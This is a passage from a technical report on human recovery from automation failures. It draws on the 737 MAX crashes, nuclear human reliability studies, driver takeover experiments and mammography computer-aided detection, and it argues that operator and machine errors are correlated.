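The written failure assessment had the same gap. Boeing's engineers recognised that one sensor could give a false reading but, using engineering judgement, did not analyse that failure. They completed their analysis of single and multiple failures before flight tests led them to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and did not repeat it afterwards. After the first crash, Boeing reviewed all this and concluded that it had not broken the FAA's rules. A draft FAA review also found no violation. If both reviews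 were right, an applicant could comply with the rules without ever showing pilots the failure it expected them to handle.

### What the crews faced

MCAS misfired on three flights that the NTSB examined, two of them on the same aeroplane. On the first, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the entire flight. After MCAS had lowered the nose several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He turned it back on, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand and landed safely.

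The next crew to fly that aeroplane met the same fault on 29 October 2018. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because they could not trust their instruments. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes, and for most of that time the crew reversed each movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. They did not fully reverse the last few, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The crew had not disconnected the electric trim, the step Boeing expected of them.

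On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59 degrees higher than the right. This crew did use the cutout switches, but only after MCAS had acted twice and the aeroplane was badly out of trim. The switches also disable the electric trim that could have corrected this, leaving only a hand wheel, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review found becomes harder to turn as the speed and the trim error increase. The flight data suggest that the crew turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and all 157 people aboard died.

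The second crash is strong evidence that information alone would not have been enough. In November 2018, the FAA had already issued an emergency directive that described the signs of a false reading and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The directive treated the cutout as the decisive action, but whether it worked also depended on how far out of trim the aeroplane was when the crew used the switches. The reviewers recommended that the procedure put enough emphasis on restoring the trim electrically before using the switches.

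This does not prove that other crews would have done the same. Training, maintenance and earlier experience also affected what happened. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which was the task of the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, whose preliminary findings it used. Its narrower conclusion was that three crews responded in three different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed in its rating.

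### An estimate of 99 pilots in 100

In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated the risk of letting the MAX continue to fly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, citing a briefing by FAA staff, reported that the analysis assumed "only one out of 100 pilots would fail to react properly". The FAA projected that without a change to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, about one every two years for 30 years.

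For an aeroplane already in service, the FAA had thus used a kind of estimate that it still describes as infeasible in its certification guidance. Even this estimate was far above the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If all 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about 35 times the limit.

The FAA nevertheless let the aeroplane fly until Boeing could change the software, which it expected by July 2019. The estimate helps explain this decision, because the MAX fleet was still small. If every aircraft had the same risk each year, the fleet of 387 that existed by March 2019 would be expected to have about 0.02 crashes in seven months.

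That reassurance depended almost entirely on the assumption that only 1% of crews would fail to respond properly. If half had failed, the expected number of crashes in those seven months would have been about one. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault by then, one had died. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that anyone had tested whether the FAA's directive raised later crews' success rate to 99%, though the FAA could reasonably hope that it would help them. The committee called the 99% figure a gross overestimate. A defensible analysis would at least have shown how the result changed if pilots did much worse.

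### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to have Boeing re-examine every MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unexpected control movements, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany them. It also wanted Boeing to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB asked for the same for all other American airliner types, and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

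Two more recommendations were for the FAA to develop reliable methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then to include those methods in its rules. The last two were for the FAA to set standards for cockpit diagnostic tools that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once, and then to require such tools on airliners.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA base assumed pilot response times on scientific studies that allow for surprise and for the conditions in which a malfunction may occur. Manufacturers would have to justify the time they assume for each failure, taking into account all its effects in the cockpit, and test pilots would wait that long before acting. The review's chairman also wanted designers to remove hazards wherever they could and to rely on pilots as little as possible.

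Congress took up several of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from GAMA, the trade association of smaller-aircraft and avionics makers, sets out the relevant parts. The Act requires the FAA to write rules that make manufacturers reassess an airliner after each significant design change, using realistic pilot response times, and give the FAA the assumptions behind the assessment. The reassessment requirement addresses the failure to repeat the MCAS analysis after the design changed. Manufacturers must also include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

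By law, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the applicant has shown that its assumptions about pilots' response times are realistic, with support from test data, analysis or another technical method. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review of such assumptions.

A special committee on aircraft certification recommended that manufacturers share their safety assumptions with airlines and use the airlines' experience to check them. The FAA (2022) responded by promising to evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards on how people and machines interact.

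The 2024 circular replaced guidance from 1988. It also carries out an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Several of its provisions are directly relevant to the MAX. An applicant who checks that a warning works for every cause of a failure would almost certainly have to simulate the sensor fault, and one who considers late action would have to account for the test pilot who took ten seconds to act. The FAA also warns against relying too heavily on crews.

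The methods the NTSB asked for are still largely missing. In 2023, GAMA found no guidance on validating a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews and proposed that industry develop its own methods, including one for response times and one for choosing representative pilots. The 2024 circular tells applicants to verify that crews will recognise and respond to a failure, but leaves the method to specialists' judgement. Boeing's specialists had also believed that their assumptions were sound. The circular gives reviewers better questions to ask, but whether this improves their conclusions will depend on the tests they demand.

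### What a learned controller changes

MCAS was a fairly easy case because it had a single function, its designers knew exactly when it would act, and pilots already had a procedure that could stop it. With most learned controllers, a crew would have fewer of these advantages.

The FAA requires the flight manual to contain procedures for the crew to follow after a failure, and each procedure has to start from something the crew can recognise. For a hydraulic system, engineers can work out how each pump, valve and pipe fails and write a checklist for the resulting signs. They cannot work out a network's failures from its weights in the same way. They can collect the errors that appear in testing, but the next error may come from a combination of light, weather and surroundings that nobody has recorded.

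Engineers can still write procedures for a learned controller without listing every internal fault. They cannot list every fault inside a modern microchip either, and the FAA lets them analyse the chip's functions instead, with cautious assumptions to cover what they do not know. They can treat a learned controller in the same way. One procedure, such as disconnecting the controller whenever the aeroplane does something unexpected, could then cover many internal causes. This approach is sensible for a controller whose errors are obvious, for example one that suddenly turns the nosewheel to one side.

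Relying on pilots to respond to a failure works much less well when the output is wrong but plausible. A runaway stabiliser moves a wheel beside the pilot's knee, so the crew can notice it. But suppose a learned landing system places the centre of the runway 15 metres too far to the left. The guidance on the displays is steady, the aeroplane follows it smoothly, and in cloud nothing looks unusual. A procedure for disconnecting the system when its guidance is wrong is useless unless the crew have another way to detect the error.

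Many failures of a learned component would also come without a warning. A network that misses a sign half in shadow raises no alert, just as it would raise none on an empty taxiway. This makes it hard to pass the FAA's first check, that the system always detects the situation and alerts the crew. Engineers could add a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but such monitors miss errors and raise false alarms. When reviewing the crew's task, applicants may normally assume that the warning system works, except for the failures it is supposed to indicate. This exception matters if the warning depends on the network's own confidence, because the fault that produces the wrong answer may also suppress the alert.

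A late warning can be as bad as none. Pai's taxiing example gives the pilot three seconds to react, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine 12 images. With the four seconds that Boeing assumed for the MAX, only about 3.5 metres would remain, enough for two images, but the program needs six detections to confirm a sign. At its highest taxiing speed, the design would therefore fail if the pilot took one more second to react, even if the network never made a mistake.

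Simulator tests are also harder to design for learned controllers. Boeing could have reproduced the MCAS fault by feeding the simulator a false angle of attack. Engineers testing a learned controller can replay errors they have already found, together with everything else the crew would see and hear at that moment, but they cannot be sure that these errors resemble the ones crews will meet in service. Retraining may also remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, as it did with the driving controller and its lidar monitor, so a crew response that passed review with one version may not be adequate for the next.

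When nobody can validate an assumption, the FAA's general rule is to make the analysis or the design more cautious, or to show that the result does not depend on the assumption. For a learned controller, the applicant could first rate each failure condition as if the crew did nothing. It could then claim credit for crew action only for errors that the crew can detect from a source other than the controller, and only where tests with ordinary airline pilots show that they detect them in time. A pilot taxiing in daylight can see a No Entry sign through the window, so some credit for the missing taxi warning is reasonable. For the landing system in cloud, the applicant would have to provide an independent position display before claiming any credit.

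## How often do operators recover, and how is it estimated?

Aviation certification judges a pilot's response to a failure as pass or fail, so the fault tree includes no probability for it. Other industries quantify it. Process plants use a standard value, nuclear analysts calculate one for each task, and carmakers estimate what share of drivers could cope.

### Credit for answering an alarm

At a chemical works or fuel depot, an operator who answers an alarm can count as a protection layer, a safeguard that can stop an accident by itself. Analysts commonly give this layer a failure probability of 0.1. They assume that one alarm in ten will not lead to the right action in time, and that the layer makes the accident ten times rarer.

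*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the 2009 final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, limits analysts to at most this factor of ten when the alarm runs through the plant's ordinary control system. The report deals mainly with petrol tanks that overflow and explode. The protection layer consists of the alarm, an operator who can work out what to do, and a valve or pump that stops the flow. None of these may depend on anything that has already failed. An analyst therefore cannot claim credit for an alarm driven by a level gauge that has stuck, or for an operator closing a valve that has already failed to close.

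The same applies to people. If an operator forgets to stop filling a tank, an analyst may have to assume that the operator will also miss the alarm that follows. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain that the cause of the first mistake, such as fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions, may still be present when the alarm sounds.

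Bridges and his co-authors, who are process safety consultants, accept 0.1 without further calculation only if four conditions hold:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- Written instructions state when to respond and how.
- One person can do it alone.
- The plant gives feedback that the action is working.

They also want the operator to need no more than half the time the process allows. In one of their examples, operators have over an hour to switch tanks after a low-level alarm. Even so, the response counts as a valid layer only once it is in a troubleshooting guide and every operator practises it once a year.

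A site is supposed to keep records of drills that support the figure it claims. By the rule of three, 30 drills without a failure support a failure probability of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, and 300 support at most 0.01. A site with 20 operators who each drill once a year would need 18 months to complete 30 drills and 15 years to complete 300. Operators may also do better in a drill than on a quiet night shift, because they know it is a test.

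Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also uses a threshold of 0.1. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classifies an alarm function with a claimed failure probability below 0.1 as a safety instrumented system. The stricter standard for such systems then applies to the whole chain, including the operator.

A factor of ten is small by aviation's standards, where using crew action to lower a failure condition from hazardous to major raises the allowed failure probability by a factor of 100. Process engineers would normally credit an operator with a factor of ten, and only if the operator had 15 minutes to act, far longer than the three seconds available to the pilot in Pai's taxiing example.

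### Calculating a human error probability

Nuclear analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate a separate probability for each important task. In its oldest widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), they break a task into steps, look up an error probability for each step in a handbook, and adjust it for conditions such as stress.

SPAR-H, a simpler method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, instruments and controls, fitness for duty, and working practices.

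Suppose a tube bursts in one of a reactor's steam generators, and the crew must work out which one. The radiation readings that would normally identify it have failed. An analyst might use a factor of 2 for high stress, 2 for moderate complexity and 50 for missing or misleading instruments, which multiply to M = 200. Simple multiplication would give a probability of 2, so when three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses

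P = 0.01 × M / [0.01 × (M − 1) + 1],

which gives 0.67. A second analyst might decide that the remaining instruments are good enough and leave out the factor of 50. The result is then 0.01 × 2 × 2, or 0.04. The two analysts disagree about one condition, and their answers differ by a factor of 17.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, treats slowness separately from error. If P_c is the probability that the crew misunderstands the situation or does the wrong thing, and P_t is the probability that it needs more time than it has, then

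P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

If crews complete a task in 20 minutes on average, and their times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, about 2% would be too late when 30 minutes are available. When 25 minutes are available, about 16% would be too late, even though the average crew would still finish with five minutes to spare. If P_c is 0.01, this reduction in available time raises the total failure probability from about 3% to 17%.

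### How well the methods predicted real crews

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the largest test of these methods, which took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with a burst steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, each in a simple and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results, and the staff who evaluated the crews did not see the predictions.

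All the crews identified the burst steam generator in the simple version. In the complex version, where the radiation indications had failed, 7 of the 14 crews did not identify it as required. The crews had the same training and the same task in both versions, so the missing indications are the obvious explanation.

After the study's organisers set aside the highest and lowest estimates, the remaining predictions for a single task still typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently cautious. One that gave the highest estimate for one task could give the lowest for another, so a regulator can't treat any method's estimates as a safe upper bound.

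Many estimates were too low for the hardest tasks. One team used a shortened version of THERP and predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed. The team assumed that crews would diagnose the situation correctly once they opened the right procedure, so it counted only mistakes in carrying out the procedure. But crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they worked through the steps.

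The complex loss of feedwater shows that following a procedure can even hinder recovery. The crews had to start an emergency method of cooling the reactor before its steam generators boiled dry. They were meant to start it when the water level was low, but two of the three level readings were wrong. Seven of ten crews started too late. Crews looked at displays of how the levels had changed over time, but they were absorbed in the steps for restoring feedwater and did not consider whether the readings made sense.

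All seven late crews then started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had expected the first failure to make a second one more likely, and one team put the probability of a second failure at 0.31. The NRC study calls such estimates pessimistic, since new information can help a crew that has gone wrong. But the evidence for this is thin, because all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time even if the true probability were 0.31.

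The small number of crews also limits what the study can show about easy tasks. When none of 14 crews fails a task, the statistical range for the failure probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13. The simulator results could therefore show that an estimate of 0.025 was far too low for a very hard task, but they could not confirm an estimate of 0.001 for an easy one. Fault trees usually need small probabilities, which have the least support.

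The Norwegian study could not fully separate the effect of a method from the effect of the analysts who used it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by assigning more than one team of analysts to each method, using crews on an American plant's simulator. Teams that used the same method still reached different results, so a human error probability depends on the analysts' understanding of the task as well as on the method.

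The tasks with missing or false indications matter most for learned controllers, because a silent error leaves operators in much the same position as the crews who had two bad level readings.

### Manual action as a backup for software

Despite these uncertainties, American nuclear regulators let operators back up digital protection systems. The applicant has to show that the plant would survive the accidents it is designed for even if a shared software error disabled every channel. The backup can be a different automatic system, or it can be the operators if they have displays and controls that the error does not affect.

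The applicant then compares the time available with the time the crew need. The time available comes from an analysis of how the accident develops. The time needed covers noticing the problem, diagnosing it and completing the action. The applicant first estimates it from the procedures, then checks it with crews in a simulator. It must be shorter than the time available, with a margin for slow crews and other uncertainties. NRC reviewers look more closely when the margin is small, for example less than 30 minutes. If the crew have 45 minutes and need 20, the margin is 25 minutes and would get the closer review.

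This is a much better model for learned controllers than a fixed reaction time. It requires the applicant to measure how long real crews take, and it rules out a backup that depends on the failed system's own displays. Few vehicles could meet these requirements, because the operator of a car or of an aircraft near the ground has only seconds to act, while a reactor crew usually has minutes.

### How many drivers could cope?

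The road-vehicle safety standard, ISO 26262, accounts for the driver in its risk ranking. Engineers rate each hazard on severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability, which is the share of drivers or other people involved who could avoid harm. The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and resembles aviation's development assurance level.

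The table below applies to a hazard with the highest severity and exposure. The last column gives the number of test drivers who would all have to succeed to support the class at 95% confidence.

| Class | Share who can usually avoid harm | Level required | Test drivers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B | 299 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | ASIL C | 29 |
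| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | ASIL D | None |

The standard's guidance accepts 20 successful test drivers as a basic indication that a situation is normally controllable. Twenty successes only support the claim that at least about 86% of drivers can control the situation, which is slightly below the class limit, but carmakers can add other evidence. Few companies would run the 299 drivers needed for a C1 rating through one dangerous scenario, so that rating usually depends on judgement.

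Controllability in this standard concerns malfunctions, such as unwanted braking. Drivers may find a performance insufficiency harder to notice, because the car does nothing unusual.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

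The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have longer, because they check the mirrors or adjust their position first. The 2.72 seconds therefore reflects what drivers chose to do as well as what they were able to do. Comparisons within single studies show which conditions changed the average:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
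|---|---|
| Driver holds a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Car asks the driver to take over, instead of giving no request | 0.58 s faster |
| Request includes a sound, instead of being only visual | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice is better supported, and it matters for interpreting the other results because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. Many of the averages therefore include drivers who had already taken over at least once that day. A driver who has to take over for the first time in a year is probably slower than these averages.

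The average response time is also a poor guide to how many drivers respond too late. According to earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds. Suppose response times average 2.7 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the standard deviation is 1.0 second, about 0.2% of drivers need more than 7 seconds. If it is 1.3 seconds, about 1% do, which is more than four times as many with the same average.

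The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no response time. A designer who used these averages to set a warning time would be ignoring the most dangerous cases. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to decide how much warning is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used a real car.

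In several of the studies, drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review found that drivers with more time took over later but handled the takeover better. An assessment therefore has to measure both when the driver first touched the controls and whether the vehicle stayed safe, for instance by how close it came to a collision.

### Failures without a warning

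In most takeover experiments, the car alerts the driver to take over, but a network that overlooks an obstacle will not trigger an alert. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this situation on a track, and Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the drivers' reactions in detail.

In an experiment, 76 people each supervised a Volvo for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits and might not handle objects in the lane, and reminders appeared whenever participants looked away too much. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a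 warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. If the same share of drivers failed to control a malfunction, the malfunction would count as difficult to control under ISO 26262.

The drivers had about three seconds to avoid the object. A car at 70 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop, so a driver who only braked had to start within 1.5 seconds, though steering around the object allowed a little longer. The object had also been briefly visible about 11 seconds before the car reached it, but the car in front then hid it again.

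Some of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold it made no difference to how they responded, and crash rates were similar with and without the requirement. The experiment shows that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent every crash, but with 30 drivers in one group and 46 in the other, it could have missed a difference in crash rates of as much as 20 percentage points.

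Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all reported high trust in its ability to handle the situation. They gave this trust rating after the crash, which may have affected their answers. Both findings are consistent with the video, in which drivers who crashed reacted later than those who did not at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking.

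These drivers were looking at the object at the end, but that did not make up for their earlier inattention. Of those who crashed, 70% had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

Some fully alert drivers would also hit an object that appears three seconds ahead, so automation cannot account for all of the 28%. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual drivers with drivers supervising a system that steered and controlled the speed, using three hazardous events in a simulator. The supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

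The track experiment is better evidence about silent failures than the averages from takeover studies, because each driver faced one unexpected event in a real car. But half an hour is short compared with the hundreds of hours that owners may use such a system without trouble, and that longer experience gives them far more reason to expect the system to act.

### Crash investigations and a test aircraft

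Accident records cover ordinary drivers who were not expecting a test. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The agency had reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 relevant. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

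In at least 59 crashes, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more. That is nearly twice the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, so slow reactions are an unlikely explanation. The drivers apparently did not realise they had to react, as in the Volvo experiment. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Tesla had changed those checks in a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the change was adequate.

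The crash files cannot show how often drivers fail to recover, because a driver who brakes in time for a stopped lorry leaves no crash report. If Tesla drivers had faced 10,000 such hazards, 211 crashes would mean that about 2% failed to recover, but if they had faced a million, it would be about 0.02%. Nobody has counted the hazards. To count them, investigators would need recordings of every time a driver overrode the system, and would have to judge which of those cases would otherwise have ended in a crash.

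Crash files can mislead about causes in a similar way. As Pipkorn and colleagues note, investigations of earlier crashes found that drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods. Investigators cannot tell how much this contributed to the crashes without knowing how often other drivers do the same and arrive safely. The track experiment suggests that it matters less than the driver's expectations.

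In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the controller off, but DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights.

This is encouraging evidence about the controllers and how the tests were run, but it contains no recoveries, like the flight record of the Space Shuttle's backup program. The test programme had made 21 flights by then. Even if no pilot had stepped in on any of them, by the rule of three an intervention could still be necessary on as many as one flight in seven.

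The safety pilots also had a different role from an airline crew or a car owner. They were professionals who knew the controller was experimental, were there to watch it, and had a prepared way to switch it off. Their success would support using such pilots in flight tests, but an assessor could learn little from it about how well a commuter would recover after using the same system every day for two years.

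### When recovery is likely

The reactor crews, alarm operators and drivers who recovered usually had a clear sign that something was wrong. For a learned controller, that sign has to come from a separate sensor or monitor.

The reactor crews also had time to understand the problem before they had to act, and the seven that responded late recovered because the plant allowed them a second chance. Designers can give drivers more time by slowing the vehicle in conditions where its controller is weaker, or by using longer-range sensors. Improving the alerts helps less once drivers already get a sound or a vibration.

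Practice also made the second takeover about a second faster. To be useful in service, practice must include the failure that operators are least likely to expect, because practising only with loud alarms does not teach them to doubt a system that appears to be working.

Finally, the machine must still be controllable when the operator takes over. The second 737 MAX that crashed hardly was by the time its crew used the cutout switches. A recovery test should therefore begin from the state in which the controller would hand over, with the speed, steering angle or trim its error has produced.

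The operator's assumed failure probability should depend on how many of these conditions hold. An independent alarm, 15 minutes to respond, written instructions and regular drills would justify a value of 0.1. A supervised car that fails without warning to brake for an object three seconds ahead meets almost none of them, so the 28% measured on the test track is a more defensible starting point.

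## Do people and machines fail independently?

The Volvo experiment's 28% is unusually useful because it measures how drivers behaved when the automation failed. Most human error probabilities are averages over occasions when the machine worked or there was no machine. Multiplying such an average by the controller's failure rate assumes that person and machine fail independently, and the result is usually too low. The calculation needs the probability that the operator fails given that the controller has failed, as at any AND gate.

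Suppose low sun shines into the cockpit on 1% of approaches to a No Entry sign. The network misses 10% of signs in low sun and none otherwise, or 0.1% overall. The pilot misses half the signs in low sun and 0.5% otherwise, or about 1% overall. All the network's misses happen in low sun, where the pilot misses half the signs, so both miss the sign on 5 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches. That is 50 times the rate of 10⁻⁵ we would get by assuming independence and multiplying the two overall rates. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs, with a person in place of one of the programs.

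### How the errors become linked

Fog and glare can keep both a camera and a human operator from seeing clearly. Rare events can also make the controller and the operator fail together, because a situation missing from the training data is often one the operator has never practised.

A shared sensor or display also links the errors, as the single sensor did on the 737 MAX. A shared source can mislead even when it works. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a worker who combines her own observation with an AI's recommendation. If both rest partly on the same evidence and she treats them as independent, she counts that evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. A pilot who checks a network's output against the picture from the network's own camera risks the same mistake. But people can also rely on the machine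 too little. On ChatBench, a data set of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, Bennouna finds that they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

The remaining two links come from how the machine affects people. When a machine is reliable, people have little reason to keep checking it and get little practice at doing its job. Its output can also influence what they look for.

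### Complacency and loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and the skills they need for a takeover fade without use. The takeover is also likely to come when conditions are unusual and the task is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

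Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people monitor automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability noticed its failures much less often than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed the failures very well. Complacency therefore seems to come partly from busy people giving their attention to other tasks, which is reasonable if the machine is usually right.

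The evidence on skill is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aeroplane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Losing these mental skills is worse for the operator of a learned controller, who has to recognise that a plausible output is wrong before handling skill can help.

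If operators check a controller less as it improves, part of the safety gain is lost. Suppose developers cut the controller's failure rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the share of failures that operators miss rises from 5% to 20%. The rate of unrecovered failures then falls from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of 2.5 instead of ten. Retraining the controller can also reduce a monitor's coverage, although the monitor itself, unlike the operator, does not change.

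### Mammogram readers as a second channel

Some of the best measurements of this dependence come from breast screening. A clinician, called a reader, examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. A computer tool marks areas that might show cancer, so that the reader does not overlook them. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed the reader and the tool as two diverse channels, as engineers would with two different programs.

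In their first model, the reader and the tool search separately, and the probability that both miss a cancer follows Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula. But the model assumes that the tool does not affect how the reader searches or judges, and the researchers saw no way to guarantee this. They replaced it with

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds) + P(reader fails | tool fails) × P(tool fails).

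The vertical bar means "given that". They applied this formula separately to easy and difficult cancers, using invented but realistic numbers:

| Cancers | Share in practice | Tool misses | Reader misses when the tool succeeds | Reader misses when the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the tool misses 10.4% of these cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. If they failed independently, both would miss 2.0%. In the table, both miss 4.8%, because the reader misses 46% of the cancers that the tool misses.

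The model also predicts that improving the tool would help more on difficult cancers than on easy ones, although most cancers are easy. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The benefit varies with how much the reader's result depends on the tool's, which is very little on easy cancers.

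To measure how readers respond to the tool's failures, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, put together 60 cases, of which 30 were cancers. The tool had missed 20 of those, far more than usual. Twenty readers examined the cases with the tool's output, and 19 different readers examined them without it. The table shows the share of decisions that correctly recalled a cancer:

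| What the tool did | Cancers | Readers with the tool | Readers without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The readers' failures depended on the tool's in two ways. Readers who never saw the tool's output missed 10% of the cancers it had marked and 54% of those it had left unmarked, so the same cancers were hard for both. Readers who saw the output missed more of the unmarked cancers, 79%. They may have searched less carefully when there were no marks. They may also have noticed something suspicious and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, although the tool was not designed to provide any.

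Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. With those six excluded, readers with the tool still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without it, 33% against 54%. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which is a more serious weakness. Readers with the tool also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. Half the cases were cancers, compared with less than 1% in real screening.

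Some readers did not notice that the tool was performing badly. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before. An operator who cannot tell that a machine has become less reliable has no reason to check it more.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, avoided the problem of comparing different readers by reanalysing a trial in which 50 readers each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool and once without it. The trial had found no significant average effect. In the reanalysis, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers when they used the tool, but the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The tool had marked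 only four of those 15.

The estimated loss among skilled readers comes from six people, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the pattern. They also chose the best readers by their scores without the tool, and people with unusually good scores tend to do worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because their measure of skill was only weakly related to the share of cancers a reader recalled. When they split the cancers by whether the tool had marked them correctly, the effect was not significant in either set of cancers. The size of the loss is therefore very uncertain, but an average effect of zero does not mean that a tool has no influence.

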